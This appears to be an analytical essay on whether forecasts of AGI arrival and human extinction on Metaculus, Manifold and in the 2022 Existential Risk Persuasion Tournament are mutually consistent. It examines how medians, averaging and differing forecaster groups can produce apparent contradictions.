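will_aldred's question on whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI uses the general AI criteria, so it matches the main timeline forecast. It belongs to Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 questions that opened in July 2024. The forecast has moved a lot since then:

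| When | Extinct five years after AGI | Forecasters | Yearly risk, if constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 1% | 70 | 0.2% |
| Early 2025 | 7% | – | 1.4% |
| October 2025 | 2% | 142 | 0.4% |
| Second half of 2026 | 1% | 168 | 0.2% |

The sevenfold rise and the fall back to 1% are less remarkable than they would be in a large, settled crowd, because this crowd was small and deeply split. In October 2024 the median on will_aldred's question was 1%, but the mean was 13.2%. If half of the 70 forecasters were at 1% or below, the other half must have averaged at least 25%, which is a yearly risk of more than 5%. With such a wide gap, a few new forecasts can move the median a lot. By the √*n* rule, about eight would have been enough at the time, and the number of forecasters doubled over the following year.

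The forecasters have also explained very little. The question had 11 comments in October 2025 and still had 11 in the second half of 2026. The Metaculus staff member who announced the series in *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus* recommended checking forecasters' reasoning before giving much weight to their predictions on certain long-term questions. That person put their own p(doom), an informal term for the chance that AI ends in disaster, at around 60%.

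Metaculus's instructions for this series may also cause errors. Forecasters are asked to assume that AGI doesn't cause extinction unless a question indicates otherwise. The extinction question has to be an exception, but someone working through the whole list could easily miss that and enter a figure that is too low. Another question in the series asks for the world population five years after AGI, and the forecast is 8.79 billion. If that question follows the general rule, its forecast isn't evidence against extinction, because it leaves out the futures in which AGI kills everyone.

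The question closes on 1 January 2036, so five full years can pass between AGI and the closing date only if AGI arrives before 2031. The October 2025 timeline forecast gives about a 37% chance of that, assuming probability is spread evenly within each quartile. The same calculation gives about 51% for the forecast from the second half of 2026, when the median date for general AI was November 2030. If Metaculus enforces the closing date, the forecast covers only futures in which AGI comes soon. Someone who expects AGI in the 2040s would then be forecasting a future they consider unlikely.

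The date may be a placeholder, though. The whole series ends a day later, and will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?* (2024) has the same closing date despite having no obvious link to that year. Many forecasters probably follow the title and think about AGI whenever it arrives. Both readings matter for the comparison with extinction by 2100.

### Does the five-year forecast fit with extinction by 2100?

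The possibility of survivors can't reconcile these two forecasts, because both are about extinction from any cause. If humans die out within five years of AGI, and AGI arrives before 2095, they have died out before 2100. The floor rule therefore gives

P(extinct by 2100) ≥ P(AGI before 2095) × P(extinct within five years | AGI before 2095)

The October 2025 timeline forecast implies a roughly 95% chance of AGI before 2095. If the 2% forecast applies to AGI at any date, the implied risk is at least 95% × 2% = 1.9%. But the forecast on jzima's question about extinction by 2100 was 1% in November 2025.

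Rounding probably doesn't explain this gap. It could if the 2% was really 1.5%, because the floor would then be 1.4% and a displayed 1% could be as high as 1.5%. But will_aldred's page on philosophical competence gave the five-year forecast as 1.8% in November 2025, which raises the floor to 1.7%, too high for a figure that rounds to 1%. Metaculus also displayed the small forecast there to a tenth of a point, so the 1% was probably close to 1.0% anyway.

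The forecasts therefore fail the test, but by less than one percentage point, and the five-year question had 142 forecasters, compared with 1,700 for the other.

If the closing date limits the condition to AGI before 2031, the forecasts pass, because the floor is only 37% × 1.8%, or about 0.7%. That leaves 0.3 percentage points for all other routes to extinction this century combined, including AGI that arrives after 2030, AGI that kills everyone more slowly, nuclear war and pandemics.

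The mismatch was much larger in early 2025. With the five-year forecast at 7%, the floor was 6.7% for AGI at any date. The February 2025 timeline forecast put the chance of AGI before 2031 at about 52%, so the floor was 3.6% even on the narrow reading. The forecast on lbiii's question was then a 2% chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive before 2100. For both the 3.6% and the 2% to be right, almost half of the extinctions within five years of AGI would have needed a cause other than AI.

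By the second half of 2026, the five-year forecast had fallen to 1%, which puts the floor at about 0.95%. This is just below the 1% forecast on jzima's question in November 2025, so the two forecasts no longer contradict each other, as long as the forecast on jzima's question hasn't fallen since. But for both to be right, almost all the risk of extinction this century would have to come in the first five years after AGI.

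### An early peak, a constant danger or a slow rise?

If the 0.4% yearly risk implied by the October 2025 forecasts lasted until 2100, the risk of extinction by the end of the century would be 25% with AGI at the start of 2028 and 18% with AGI in 2050. Weighting these risks by the forecast dates gives about 20% overall, twenty times the direct forecast. Forecasters who accept both extinction figures therefore have to believe that the danger almost disappears five years after AGI arrives. Even then, the October 2025 figures are consistent only if rounding or the closing date explains the remaining gap.

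A sharp early peak makes sense if the danger comes from a single transition. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) distinguishes risks that recur each year, such as an asteroid strike, from risks tied to a one-time event. The creation of AGI could be a one-time event. A few years might be enough to find out whether the first very powerful system is aligned with human goals, and an aligned one could help prevent later disasters.

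Other dangers would recur, since people could ask an AI for help with a biological weapon in any year, and a new developer could make a new mistake. The risk could also rise slowly as AI systems become more capable and people hand over more decisions to them. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* attributes the existential risk to superintelligence, which might arrive much more than five years after AGI. In the second half of 2026, the upper quartile on Metaculus for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence was 117 months. Counting from the median date for weak AGI, September 2027, superintelligence would then arrive in June 2037. The five-year window after the median date for general AI would close in November 2035, before superintelligence existed.

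The 50% risk of existential catastrophe from AGI in the late 2020s is compatible with any of these paths. If AGI arrives at the start of 2028, spreading the 50% over five years gives 12.9% a year, spreading it until 2100 gives 1.0%, and spreading it until 2125, when the question resolves, gives 0.7%. The next table compares three paths that all reach 50% by 2125:

| Path | Yearly risk | Catastrophe within five years | Catastrophe before 2100 |
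|---|---|---|---|
| Early peak | 12.9% for five years, then zero | 50% | 50% |
| Constant | 0.7% throughout | 3.5% | 40% |
| Slow rise | Steady climb from zero to 1.4% | 0.2% | 32% |

If every existential catastrophe killed everyone, the early peak would contradict the 2% five-year forecast. The slow rise and the constant risk give 0.2% and 3.5% respectively for the first five years, so a path between them would match the forecast. A person could therefore consistently think that early AGI has a 50% chance of killing everyone eventually and only a 2% chance of doing so within five years.

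This doesn't work for the crowd as a whole, because of its forecast for 2100. Even on the slow rise, 32% of the futures with early AGI would end in extinction before 2100. The October 2025 timeline gives early AGI a 32% chance, so these futures alone would add about 10 percentage points to the risk of extinction this century. To keep that contribution to 1%, about 47 of the 50 percentage points would have to fall between 2100 and 2125, after at least 70 years of near-perfect safety. A different risk path can't replace the assumption that people survive most of the catastrophes. With that assumption, an early peak is possible again, but someone would have to be alive five years after AGI in at least 96% of the catastrophes.

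The forecasts for later AGI arrival are also evidence against a constant yearly risk, even allowing for the shorter time left before 2125. At 0.7% a year, the chance of a catastrophe by 2125 would be about 41% if AGI arrived in 2050 and about 27% if it arrived in 2080. In autumn 2025, the Metaculus forecasts for those periods were only 16% and 15%. The shorter window explains a good part of the drop in risk for AGI in 2080, but little of the drop for AGI in 2050.

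### When do forecasters expect the catastrophe?

Two Metaculus questions are directly about timing. The first, *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century* (2019), is about the date of a global catastrophe caused by AI. The second, *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), is about the date of the last human death. Both are conditional on the disaster happening, so an early forecast date doesn't mean that the disaster is likely.

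| Event, October 2025 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI arrives | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| AI catastrophe, if there is one this century | September 2029 | April 2036 | December 2051 |
| Last death, if AI causes extinction before 2300 | May 2033 | February 2046 | 2086 |

The forecast dates for AGI and the catastrophe are close, with lower quartiles 11 months apart and medians less than three years apart. These short gaps don't necessarily mean that forecasters expect AGI to start killing people almost immediately, or that some expect the catastrophe before AGI.

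Neither conclusion follows, because the two forecasts cover different sets of futures. The AGI forecast covers all futures, and the catastrophe forecast covers only those in which a catastrophe happens. If early AGI is more dangerous, early arrivals make up a larger share of the futures with a catastrophe. The effect is easier to see with 1,000 futures, using the October 2025 dates and the autumn 2025 risks of existential catastrophe:

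| When AGI arrives | Futures | Futures with a catastrophe | Share of all futures | Share of catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 320 | 160 | 32% | 53% |
| 2030 to 2039 | 320 | 90 | 32% | 30% |
| 2040 to 2059 | 240 | 38 | 24% | 13% |
| 2060 to 2099 | 80 | 12 | 8% | 4% |
| 2100 or later, or never | 40 | 0 | 4% | 0% |

AGI comes before 2030 in about a third of the 1,000 futures but in more than half of the 300 with a catastrophe. The median date for AGI is June 2033 across all the futures and around September 2029, almost four years earlier, in those with a catastrophe.

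If every catastrophe came exactly two years after AGI, the median date for a catastrophe would be September 2031. That is 21 months before the median date for AGI, even though AGI comes first in every future, so a crowd could forecast both dates without contradicting itself.

The forecast catastrophe date of April 2036 is about six and a half years after September 2029. A difference between medians isn't the same as the median delay, but this one suggests that forecasters expect a wait of years rather than months. The table uses risks of existential catastrophe, while the timing question is about mass death, so the calculation also assumes that the two kinds of risk fall at a similar rate the later AGI arrives. A weaker AI system could also cause a catastrophe that counts for this question, so the catastrophe could come before AGI.

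The timing forecast may also be out of date. Metaculus's median date for a catastrophe was June 2036 in December 2024 and May 2036 in July 2025, when the question still showed 161 forecasters. Over roughly the same months, the median for general AI moved almost two years earlier and then more than two years later. If forecasters were keeping the two forecasts consistent, the catastrophe date should have moved too. A few updates can evidently shift it by six months, though, since with 164 forecasters it was April 2036 in October 2025 and October 2036 at another point that year.

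The forecast for the last death has a long tail. In early 2025, the most likely date was around the middle of 2031, about a year after the median date for AGI at the time. But in January 2025 the median on Metaculus was March 2046, and the upper quartile was January 2101. By October the upper quartile had shifted earlier, to 2086. These forecasters seem to expect the greatest danger soon after AGI, followed by decades in which extinction remains possible.

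In October 2025, half of the probability for the last death was after February 2046. A death that late can fall within five years of AGI only if AGI arrives after February 2041, and only about 16% of the catastrophes in the table involve AGI arriving that late. If extinctions are distributed across arrival dates in the same way, at least 34% of them (50% − 16%) come more than five years after AGI.

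The five-year forecast of 2% would then cover at most two thirds of the extinction risk from AGI, assuming that AI causes nearly all extinctions soon after AGI and that the forecast applies whenever AGI arrives. The full risk would be about 3% or more. With three quarters of that risk falling before 2086, the risk of extinction by 2100 would be above 2%, more than twice the direct forecast of 1%. The direct forecast is consistent only with an early peak in risk, but the timing forecast puts too much probability in later decades for such a peak. However, only 71 people had answered the timing question, so the disagreement may be between them and the much larger crowd that answered jzima's question.

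### Manifold's deadlines for extinction by AI

Manifold's markets on extinction by AI also seem to imply an early peak. In early 2025, separate markets on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all had prices of 12% or 13%. These prices imply a risk of at most one percentage point between 2060 and 2150, or about 0.01% a year if humanity survives until 2060.

For the 2030 deadline there were two markets with very different prices. The one created by Martin Randall was at 5%, and Yudkowsky's was at 13%. Taking 13% as the price for 2060 and later, they imply these yearly risks:

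| Period | If the risk before 2030 is 5% | If the risk before 2030 is 13% |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 to 2030 | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| 2030 to 2060 | 0.3% | 0% |
| 2060 to 2150 | 0% | 0% |

The higher price implies that all the danger until 2150 falls within five years. That would be a strange belief for anyone who thought AGI might arrive after 2030, and probably no trader held it. People who share Yudkowsky's views may have been more likely to find his market, and its refund design rewards traders for guessing what others will think. The 5% price is easier to defend. It implies a high risk in the late 2020s, a lower one for the next three decades and almost none after that.

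Even so, the flat prices after 2060 may not reflect any view about timing. If these markets work like opinion polls, as scrooge mcduck complained, traders may be ignoring the deadline and answering only whether AI will kill everyone. That would explain why the four prices are nearly identical.

Forecasters who think more carefully about dates don't always expect the danger to come so early. In a comment on *Will humanity go extinct*, one Manifold user gave more weight to unknown dangers from superintelligence "in a few decades" than in the next seven years. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the same people forecast several deadlines, also produced a later peak in yearly risk. The AI experts' median chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity was 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. The yearly risk was therefore 0.04% before 2030, 0.24% from 2030 to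 2050 and 0.15% from 2050 to 2100. The superforecasters gave much lower chances, but their yearly risk was also highest between 2030 and 2050 and fell only slightly afterwards.

An early peak also implies that market prices should fall as years pass without a catastrophe, because each year survived removes part of the risk. Suppose that in early 2025 the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 13%, all of it spread evenly over the years before 2030. After about 16 months of survival, the remaining risk would be roughly 10%. If only 5 of the 13 percentage points fell before 2030, it would be just under 12%. A Manifold market for the 2100 deadline in Dillard's *Markets by James Dillard* stood at 14% in June 2026, with 814 traders. Traders may have become more worried as AI advanced, which would have offset the fall, or they may not have been thinking about the timing of the risk.

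## Do the contradictions come from the forecasters or from combining their answers?

The calculations so far treat the Metaculus forecasts as if they all came from one person, but each figure combines many people's answers. The figures can contradict each other even if each person's forecasts are coherent.

### Three coherent people, one incoherent crowd

Suppose three people forecast whether AGI will arrive by 2100 and whether it will cause a catastrophe. Only AGI can cause this kind of catastrophe, so each person's forecast of the catastrophe is their probability that AGI arrives multiplied by their probability of catastrophe if it does.

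| | AGI by 2100 | Catastrophe, if AGI arrives | Catastrophe overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Ben | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Chloe | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 9% |
| Mean | 50% | 50% | 14.3% |

Ana, Ben and Chloe's individual forecasts all satisfy the product rule, but their medians don't. Multiplying the medians for AGI and for its dangers gives a floor of 25% for the overall risk, but the median overall risk is only 9%. A bettor could make a guaranteed profit against the medians, though not against any of the three people. The medians are inconsistent because they come from different people. Ben has the middle forecast for AGI and for its dangers, but his overall risk is the highest of the three, so the median overall risk is someone else's.

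Means do better here, but 14.3% is still 10.7 points below the floor. The remaining gap comes from a correlation between the two beliefs. Ana expects AGI and thinks it fairly safe, while Chloe thinks it very dangerous and doubts that it will arrive. In general,

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

where the covariance is positive if the two beliefs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Here it is −10.7 percentage points. If Ana and Chloe swapped their views on the danger, their overall risks would be 81% and 1%. The median would then be 25%, which matches the product, and the mean would be 35.7%, well above the floor. So for means to fail the floor test, people who think AGI is likely must tend to think it is safe.

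Correlation also matters for longer chains, such as the three Ragnarök forecasts for AI-caused near-extinction. With the figures from the winter of 2024–25, multiplying the three answers gives 0.3% for a hypothetical person at the lower quartile on every question, 5.8% for one at the median and 32% for one at the upper quartile. These products average 12.7%. Averaging the three people's answers to each question first and then multiplying the averages gives only 6.8%, because this ignores the fact that the same person is pessimistic on every question.

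Medians can also fail to add up to 100%. If three people each put 80% on a different arrival period for AGI and 10% on each of the other two periods, the median for every period is 10%, and the medians total 30%. Metaculus avoids this on date questions by averaging, but the Ragnarök shares are separate medians, so their total of 105% doesn't prove that any forecaster made a mistake.

Combining answers is less of a problem for nested questions. If every forecaster thinks extinction is no more likely than a milder catastrophe, the group's medians and means will follow the same order. So if the same people answered both questions and their combined forecasts break this rule, the contradiction must come from at least one forecaster's own answers.

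### Different people and old forecasts

On Metaculus, though, not everyone answers every question. Suppose two camps both give AGI a 90% chance. The worried camp puts the risk of extinction at 50% if AGI arrives, or 45% overall. The sceptics put it at 1%, or 0.9% overall. If mostly worried people answer the question about the dangers of AGI, and mostly sceptics answer a general question about extinction, the site will show 50% for the first and about 1% for the second. A 90% chance of AGI and a 50% risk if it arrives imply an overall risk of at least 45%, so the site's forecasts contradict each other even though each forecaster is consistent.

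The medians on two questions can contradict each other even if the groups of forecasters answering them differ only slightly. If 101 people answer a question, the median is a worried forecaster's answer when 51 are worried, but a sceptic's when only 50 are.

Old forecasts have a similar effect. Suppose everyone gives AGI a 40% chance and catastrophe a 25% chance if AGI arrives, for an overall risk of 10%. Then a new AI system is released, and they all raise their chance of AGI to 80%. They now believe the overall risk is 20%, but if they update only the AGI question, the site will still show 10% for catastrophe. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, but this helps only if some people return to update their catastrophe forecasts.

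### The 57 months and the 26 months

All of these explanations came up in a dispute about Metaculus's AGI dates. A LessWrong post, *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, compared the median date for weak AGI, then 14 April 2026, with the median for general AI, then 26 January 2031, about 57 months later. But on a question about the time from weak AGI to the first superintelligence, the median was 25.82 months.

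One reply suggested that Metaculus had too few motivated forecasters to remove such errors. Another said that different people might be answering each question, and that keeping every forecast up to date is hard. A third pointed out that the difference between two medians isn't the median difference, so even one consistent person could give figures like these.

For example, suppose someone thinks three futures are equally likely:

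| | Weak AGI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future 1 | 2025 | 2031 | 6 years |
| Future 2 | 2026 | 2028 | 2 years |
| Future 3 | 2031 | 2033 | 2 years |
| Median | 2026 | 2031 | 2 years |

The median dates are 60 months apart, but the median gap is 24 months, almost the same mismatch as on Metaculus. Averages don't have this problem. The average dates are 40 months apart, and the average gap is also 40 months.

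The forecasts for the gap are lopsided enough for this to matter. When the Metaculus question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) had 320 forecasters, the median forecast was 29.9 months, with quartiles of about 8 and 120 months and a 12.1% chance of more than 600 months. These figures imply an average gap of at least about 98 months, more than three times the median.

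The two gaps also end at different points, the 57-month gap at general AI and the 26-month gap at superintelligence. The post's author reported that the gap question defined strong AI the same way as the general AI question, but its title is about superintelligence. If general AI has to come first, the gap to superintelligence should be longer, which makes the mismatch worse. But it could be shorter if the model car requirement delays general AI. The starting point was also uncertain, because the author couldn't tell which definition of weak AGI applied.

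The mismatch has since narrowed:

| When | Months between the two AGI medians | Median months from weak AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the post | 57 | 26 |
| Late October 2025 | 68 | 33 |
| Second half of 2026 | 38 | 28 |

Most of the narrowing came from the earlier date for general AI. In late October 2025, Metaculus had about 1,800 forecasters on that question and 332 on the gap, so many people who forecast the date did not forecast the gap. The smaller crowd's median is also less stable. It was 42.2 months when casens's question had 283 forecasters and 29.9 months when it had 320.

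An older version of the mismatch was much larger. A commenter on *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* was confused by an 11-year gap between weak and general AI, when superintelligence was supposed to follow the first AGI by about ten months. Someone replied that this was an inconsistency people had pointed out at least twice before without it being corrected. Taking medians could in theory produce a mismatch that large, but only if beliefs were far more lopsided than in the example above.

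Taking medians can't explain the apparent contradiction between another pair of related questions. Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) is about the time until the first superintelligent "oracle", a system that only answers questions. If such an oracle counts as superintelligent AI, it can't arrive before the first superintelligent AI. But in late October 2025, the median was 22.4 months for the oracle and 32.6 months for superintelligent AI of any kind. If every forecaster puts two events in the same order, the medians will keep that order, so the explanation must be different forecasters, different definitions or people who contradicted themselves.

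### What averaging does to conditional forecasts

Opinion pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one. The simplest method, linear pooling, averages them, sometimes giving some people more weight. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews the main methods, and Leitgeb's *Imaging all the People* cites it for a result that bears directly on AGI forecasts. Except in trivial cases, averaging people's conditional probabilities gives a different answer from averaging their unconditional probabilities and then calculating the conditional probability from those averages.

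Ana, Ben and Chloe's conditional forecasts, for example, average 50%. But their average chance of AGI is 50%, and their average chance of both AGI and a catastrophe is 14.3%. The conditional risk consistent with those two averages is 28.7%, found by dividing the chance of both by the chance of AGI.

Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), set out a theorem by Albert Madansky on when the two methods agree. For two people, at least one of these must be true:

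- one person has all the weight;
- they agree on the conditional probability, here the risk if AGI arrives;
- they agree on the chance of the condition, here the arrival of AGI.

They also describe a result by Howard Raiffa that explains the 28.7%. To get the figure that fits, each person's weight has to be proportional to the chance they gave the condition. Ana gave AGI a 90% chance, so she gets 60% of the weight. Ben gets 33% and Chloe 7%:

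(0.60 × 10%) + (0.33 × 50%) + (0.07 × 90%) ≈ 28.7%

A simple average of conditional forecasts gives Chloe's forecast of what happens after AGI the same weight as Ana's, even though Chloe thinks AGI is unlikely to arrive.

There is a case for the unequal weights. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, two equally expert people disagree about whether a horse won yesterday's race, and then a newspaper reports that it did. The person who thought it had won now has the better record and arguably deserves more weight on today's race. Similarly, if AGI arrives, Ana will have been closer to the truth than Chloe, and forecasters might reasonably trust her more about its dangers. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) also rejects the idea that, when people start from different beliefs, combining those beliefs before learning something should always give the same answer as combining them afterward.

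A more basic problem with medians is that they can be incoherent even when every forecaster is coherent. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) explains a theorem about methods that combine the answers to each question separately and leave people's opinions unchanged when everyone agrees on everything. If there are more than two possible outcomes, the only such methods that always produce coherent probabilities are weighted averages. Taking the median of each question meets both conditions but isn't a weighted average, so it must give incoherent results for some groups of coherent forecasters.

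Geometric pooling multiplies people's probabilities for each possible outcome, takes a root, and scales the results so that they total 100%. Dietrich and List show that it gives the same answer whether people learn something before or after they combine their views. But it can change a probability that everyone agrees on. In another of Elkin and Pettigrew's examples, two people agree on a 50% chance of no rain but disagree about how likely heavy and light rain are. Pooling the three outcomes raises the chance of no rain to about 51%.

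No formula can avoid both problems except by copying one person's answers. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports this result, along with the reply from Genest and Zidek, among others, that a combined forecast doesn't need to behave like an individual's belief because it isn't one. This is a fair defence of the crowd, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to act on a 30% risk or a 1% risk.

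### How much of the Metaculus mismatch could this explain?

The implied risk of existential catastrophe is 30%, but the forecast for extinction was 1% in autumn 2025. This gap could exist because people would survive nearly every catastrophe, but combining the answers could also account for some of it.

If the same people answered every question, there is a limit to how much the use of medians could have raised the total risk. At least half of them gave a risk of 15% or more if AGI arrived between 2060 and 2099. If these people also thought that earlier AGI would be at least as dangerous, as all but two of 38 people did in the 2022 forum poll, they would have given at least 15% for every period. Nearly everyone also expected AGI this century. The average chance of AGI before 2100 was about 96%, so no more than 8% of the crowd can have put it below 50%. About half of the crowd should therefore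 have had a total risk of roughly 14% or more. The use of medians could have raised a typical total from 14% to 30%, but not from 1% to 30%.

If forecasts were combined using averages instead of medians, combining them could produce the contradictions only if people who expect AGI soon also think it safer than other people do. The evidence suggests the opposite, since AI specialists in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected AGI sooner than the superforecasters did and also thought it more dangerous.

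Outdated forecasts probably explain little of the contradiction. Moving the timeline by two years changes the 30% total by only about four percentage points. The extinction forecast was also still changing, rising from 0.3% to 1% between July and November 2025. The risks for each arrival period may have been out of date, but they would have to fall enormously to bring the total close to 1%.

Differences in who answered each question could explain much more of the gap. In January 2025, lbiii's question about AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive had a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%, so the upper half of its forecasters must have averaged at least 37%. The question about arrival dates might have attracted more of these worried forecasters than the question about extinction did. This is probably the best explanation for a large part of the gap, but confirming it would require the individual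 forecasts.

### People who forecast both the dates and the danger

The forecasts of a single person avoid these problems. Eli Lifland's own sum, from when he started the forum poll in September 2022, looks like this in full:

| When AGI arrives | Chance | Risk of existential catastrophe, if so | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025 to 2029 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
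| 2030 to 2039 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% |
| 2040 to 2059 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 2060 or later | 38% | 45% | 17.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45% |

He was roughly translating his overall view into the five estimates, so the total's match with his earlier guess of about 50% isn't independent confirmation. The total also assumes that AGI arrives eventually. If 10 of the last 38 percentage points were for AGI never arriving, the total would fall to about 46%.

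His other forecasts from about that time provide a less circular check. He gave an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100 and a 35% chance that misaligned AI would take over by then. If transformative AI means roughly the same as AGI, the table leaves an 18% chance that it arrives between 2060 and 2099. The risk from AGI that arrives this century is then about 41%. This should be higher than 35% because it also includes people misusing AI and catastrophes after 2100, so these forecasts are consistent too.

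Lifland also collected forecasts from eleven members of Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group he co-founded. For each question, he dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. He also gave separate figures for the five members who, before joining the group, hadn't been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

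| Forecast, September 2022 | All 11 | The five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10% to 70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45% to 80% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% to 98% |
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | 14% | 3% to 91.5% |

The group didn't forecast the chance of AGI by 2070, but a straight line between its figures for 2042 and 2100 gives 52% for all 11 members and 51% for the five. Multiplying these by the forecast risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives gives minimums of 20% and 12% for the takeover forecasts. The actual takeover forecasts are higher, at 25% and 14%, so the group passes. Forecasts below the minimums wouldn't have proved a contradiction, because the 38% risk for all 11 members includes other AI catastrophes and has no deadline.

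The takeover forecasts are slightly too high for this test because they were made "barring an earlier catastrophe". The group also gave an 81% chance of transformative AI by 2100, with the same condition, and a 73% chance of AGI by 2100 without it. If "transformative AI" and "AGI" mean the same thing, these answers imply about a 10% chance of an earlier catastrophe. Adjusting for that lowers the 25% forecast to about 23% and the 14% forecast to just under 13%, which are still above both floors.

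The group's method doesn't guarantee this consistency. Samotsvety's members disagreed much less about whether AGI would arrive this century than about its dangers. That may have helped, because agreement on the condition (here, AGI's arrival) is one of Madansky's exceptions.

One member put the chance of takeover by 2100 at 91.5%, but nobody put the chance of AGI by 2100 above 80%. This member's answers are consistent only if they thought an earlier catastrophe had at least a 12.6% chance, or that AI could take over without being AGI. The second is possible, because the survey required AGI to transform the world about as much as cheap replacements for all human labour would, and an AI could perhaps seize control before that happened.

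### Did the superforecasters contradict themselves?

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament seem to fail the floor test. Those who took a later survey had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. In the survey, they put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. Both figures can be right only if the chance of AGI by 2070 is at most 22.5% (0.225% ÷ 1%). But the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, which implies at least a 50% chance by 2070.

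The definitions resolve most of this. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the timeline results with the Forecasting Research Institute, "advanced AI" meant a system that could pass four tests: a two-hour Turing test, questions from many subjects, programming problems and *Montezuma's Revenge*. For the 1% forecast, AGI meant AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the world to a similar degree. The superforecasters thought this was much less likely:

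| What has to exist by 2070 | Superforecasters' chance | Chance × 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI that passes the four tests | At least 50% | At least 0.5% |
| AI that the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts as AGI | About 42% | 0.42% |
| AGI that can replace human labour | 13% | 0.13% |

The 42% is a linear interpolation between their forecasts for 2050 and 2100. Only the last row uses the same definition as the 1% risk, and its floor of 0.13% is below the overall forecast of 0.225%. The remaining 0.095 percentage points would have to come from futures without AGI by 2070, which implies a risk of about 0.11% in those futures. That seems reasonable for people who think AGI makes extinction much more likely.

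The samples differ too, with 32 to 34 superforecasters answering the question about the four tests and 78 answering the survey. Forecasting in the tournament ended in October 2022, while the survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The outcomes were also slightly different, because the tournament asked about AI causing extinction or leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive, while the survey asked about extinction without specifying a cause. These differences make 22.5% a rough limit, and there is no good evidence of a contradiction.

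The tournament's AI specialists also pass the consistency check. They put the risk of extinction from AI at 2%, and the risk of extinction if AGI arrived by 2070 at 6%. For those figures to be consistent, their chance of AGI by 2070 could be at most 33%, and they gave 20%.

The survey does contain a contradiction that neither definitions nor medians explain. It defined transformative AI purely by economic growth, as any scenario in which world output in one year is more than 15% above its previous record. The specialists gave this a 15% chance by 2070, but they gave the same jump in output only a 5% chance by 2100 when the survey didn't call it transformative AI. By the nesting rule, the 2100 figure should be at least as high as the 2070 figure.

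Hadshar lists 23 specialists for each answer. If they were the same people, at least one of them must have contradicted themselves, because if everyone gives the broader event at least as high a probability as the narrower one, the medians will too. The problem probably wasn't just one careless person, since the superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, giving 3.8% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100. The name "transformative AI" may have made people think of powerful machines instead of a growth statistic, which is the kind of effect support theory predicts.

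Lifland thought most AI experts had incoherent views about very powerful AI because they didn't see forecasting it as their job. That could explain the specialists' answers, but not the superforecasters'.

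## Why do the contradictions persist, and could a platform remove them?

Even serious forecasters have little reason to make their answers consistent. Metaculus scores each question separately, using only the forecast and the outcome, so there is no extra penalty for AGI and extinction forecasts that contradict each other. At least one of those forecasts must be off, which lowers the forecaster's score, but the loss is usually small and may not show up until 2100. Anyone who cares about their ranking would probably do better to spend the time on questions that resolve next month.

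### Why traders leave the gaps open

On Manifold, a contradiction is in principle a chance to make money. Between April and June 2026, one market gave a 24% chance of no AGI by 2040, another gave a 45% chance of doom if AGI arrived by then, and a third gave a 14% chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2100. If "doom" means extinction before 2100, the first two prices imply a risk of at least 76% × 45% = 34%, so the third is 20 points too low. A trader could then buy

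- 100 "yes" shares in extinction, for 14 mana;
- 100 "no" shares in doom, for 55 mana, assuming that Manifold refunds them if AGI doesn't arrive by 2040;
- 45 shares in "no AGI by 2040", for 10.8 mana.

The three bets cost 79.8 mana, and they return at least 100:

| What happens | Extinction shares | Doom shares | AGI shares | Total returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2040, extinction | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
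| AGI by 2040, no extinction | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| No AGI by 2040, extinction | 100 | 55 (refund) | 45 | 200 |
| No AGI by 2040, no extinction | 0 | 55 (refund) | 45 | 100 |

A guaranteed 25% profit comes to only about 0.3% a year if the trader has to wait until 2100 for the full payout. Someone who pays 0.60 mana for a share they think is worth 0.75 also expects to make 25%, and they may only have to wait a few months. If AGI doesn't arrive by 2040, more than two thirds of the money in the guaranteed trade will have earned nothing for 14 years in a market that is then cancelled.

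The guarantee also depends on "doom" meaning extinction. If a permanent AI dictatorship also counted, the doom bet, the extinction bet and the bet against AGI could all lose. The trader would then lose all 79.8 mana in the kind of future that could make the three prices consistent. Even if the extinction shares won, nobody would be alive to collect the payout. Thin trading also limits the profit, because the AGI market had only 42 traders and buying many shares would quickly move its price.

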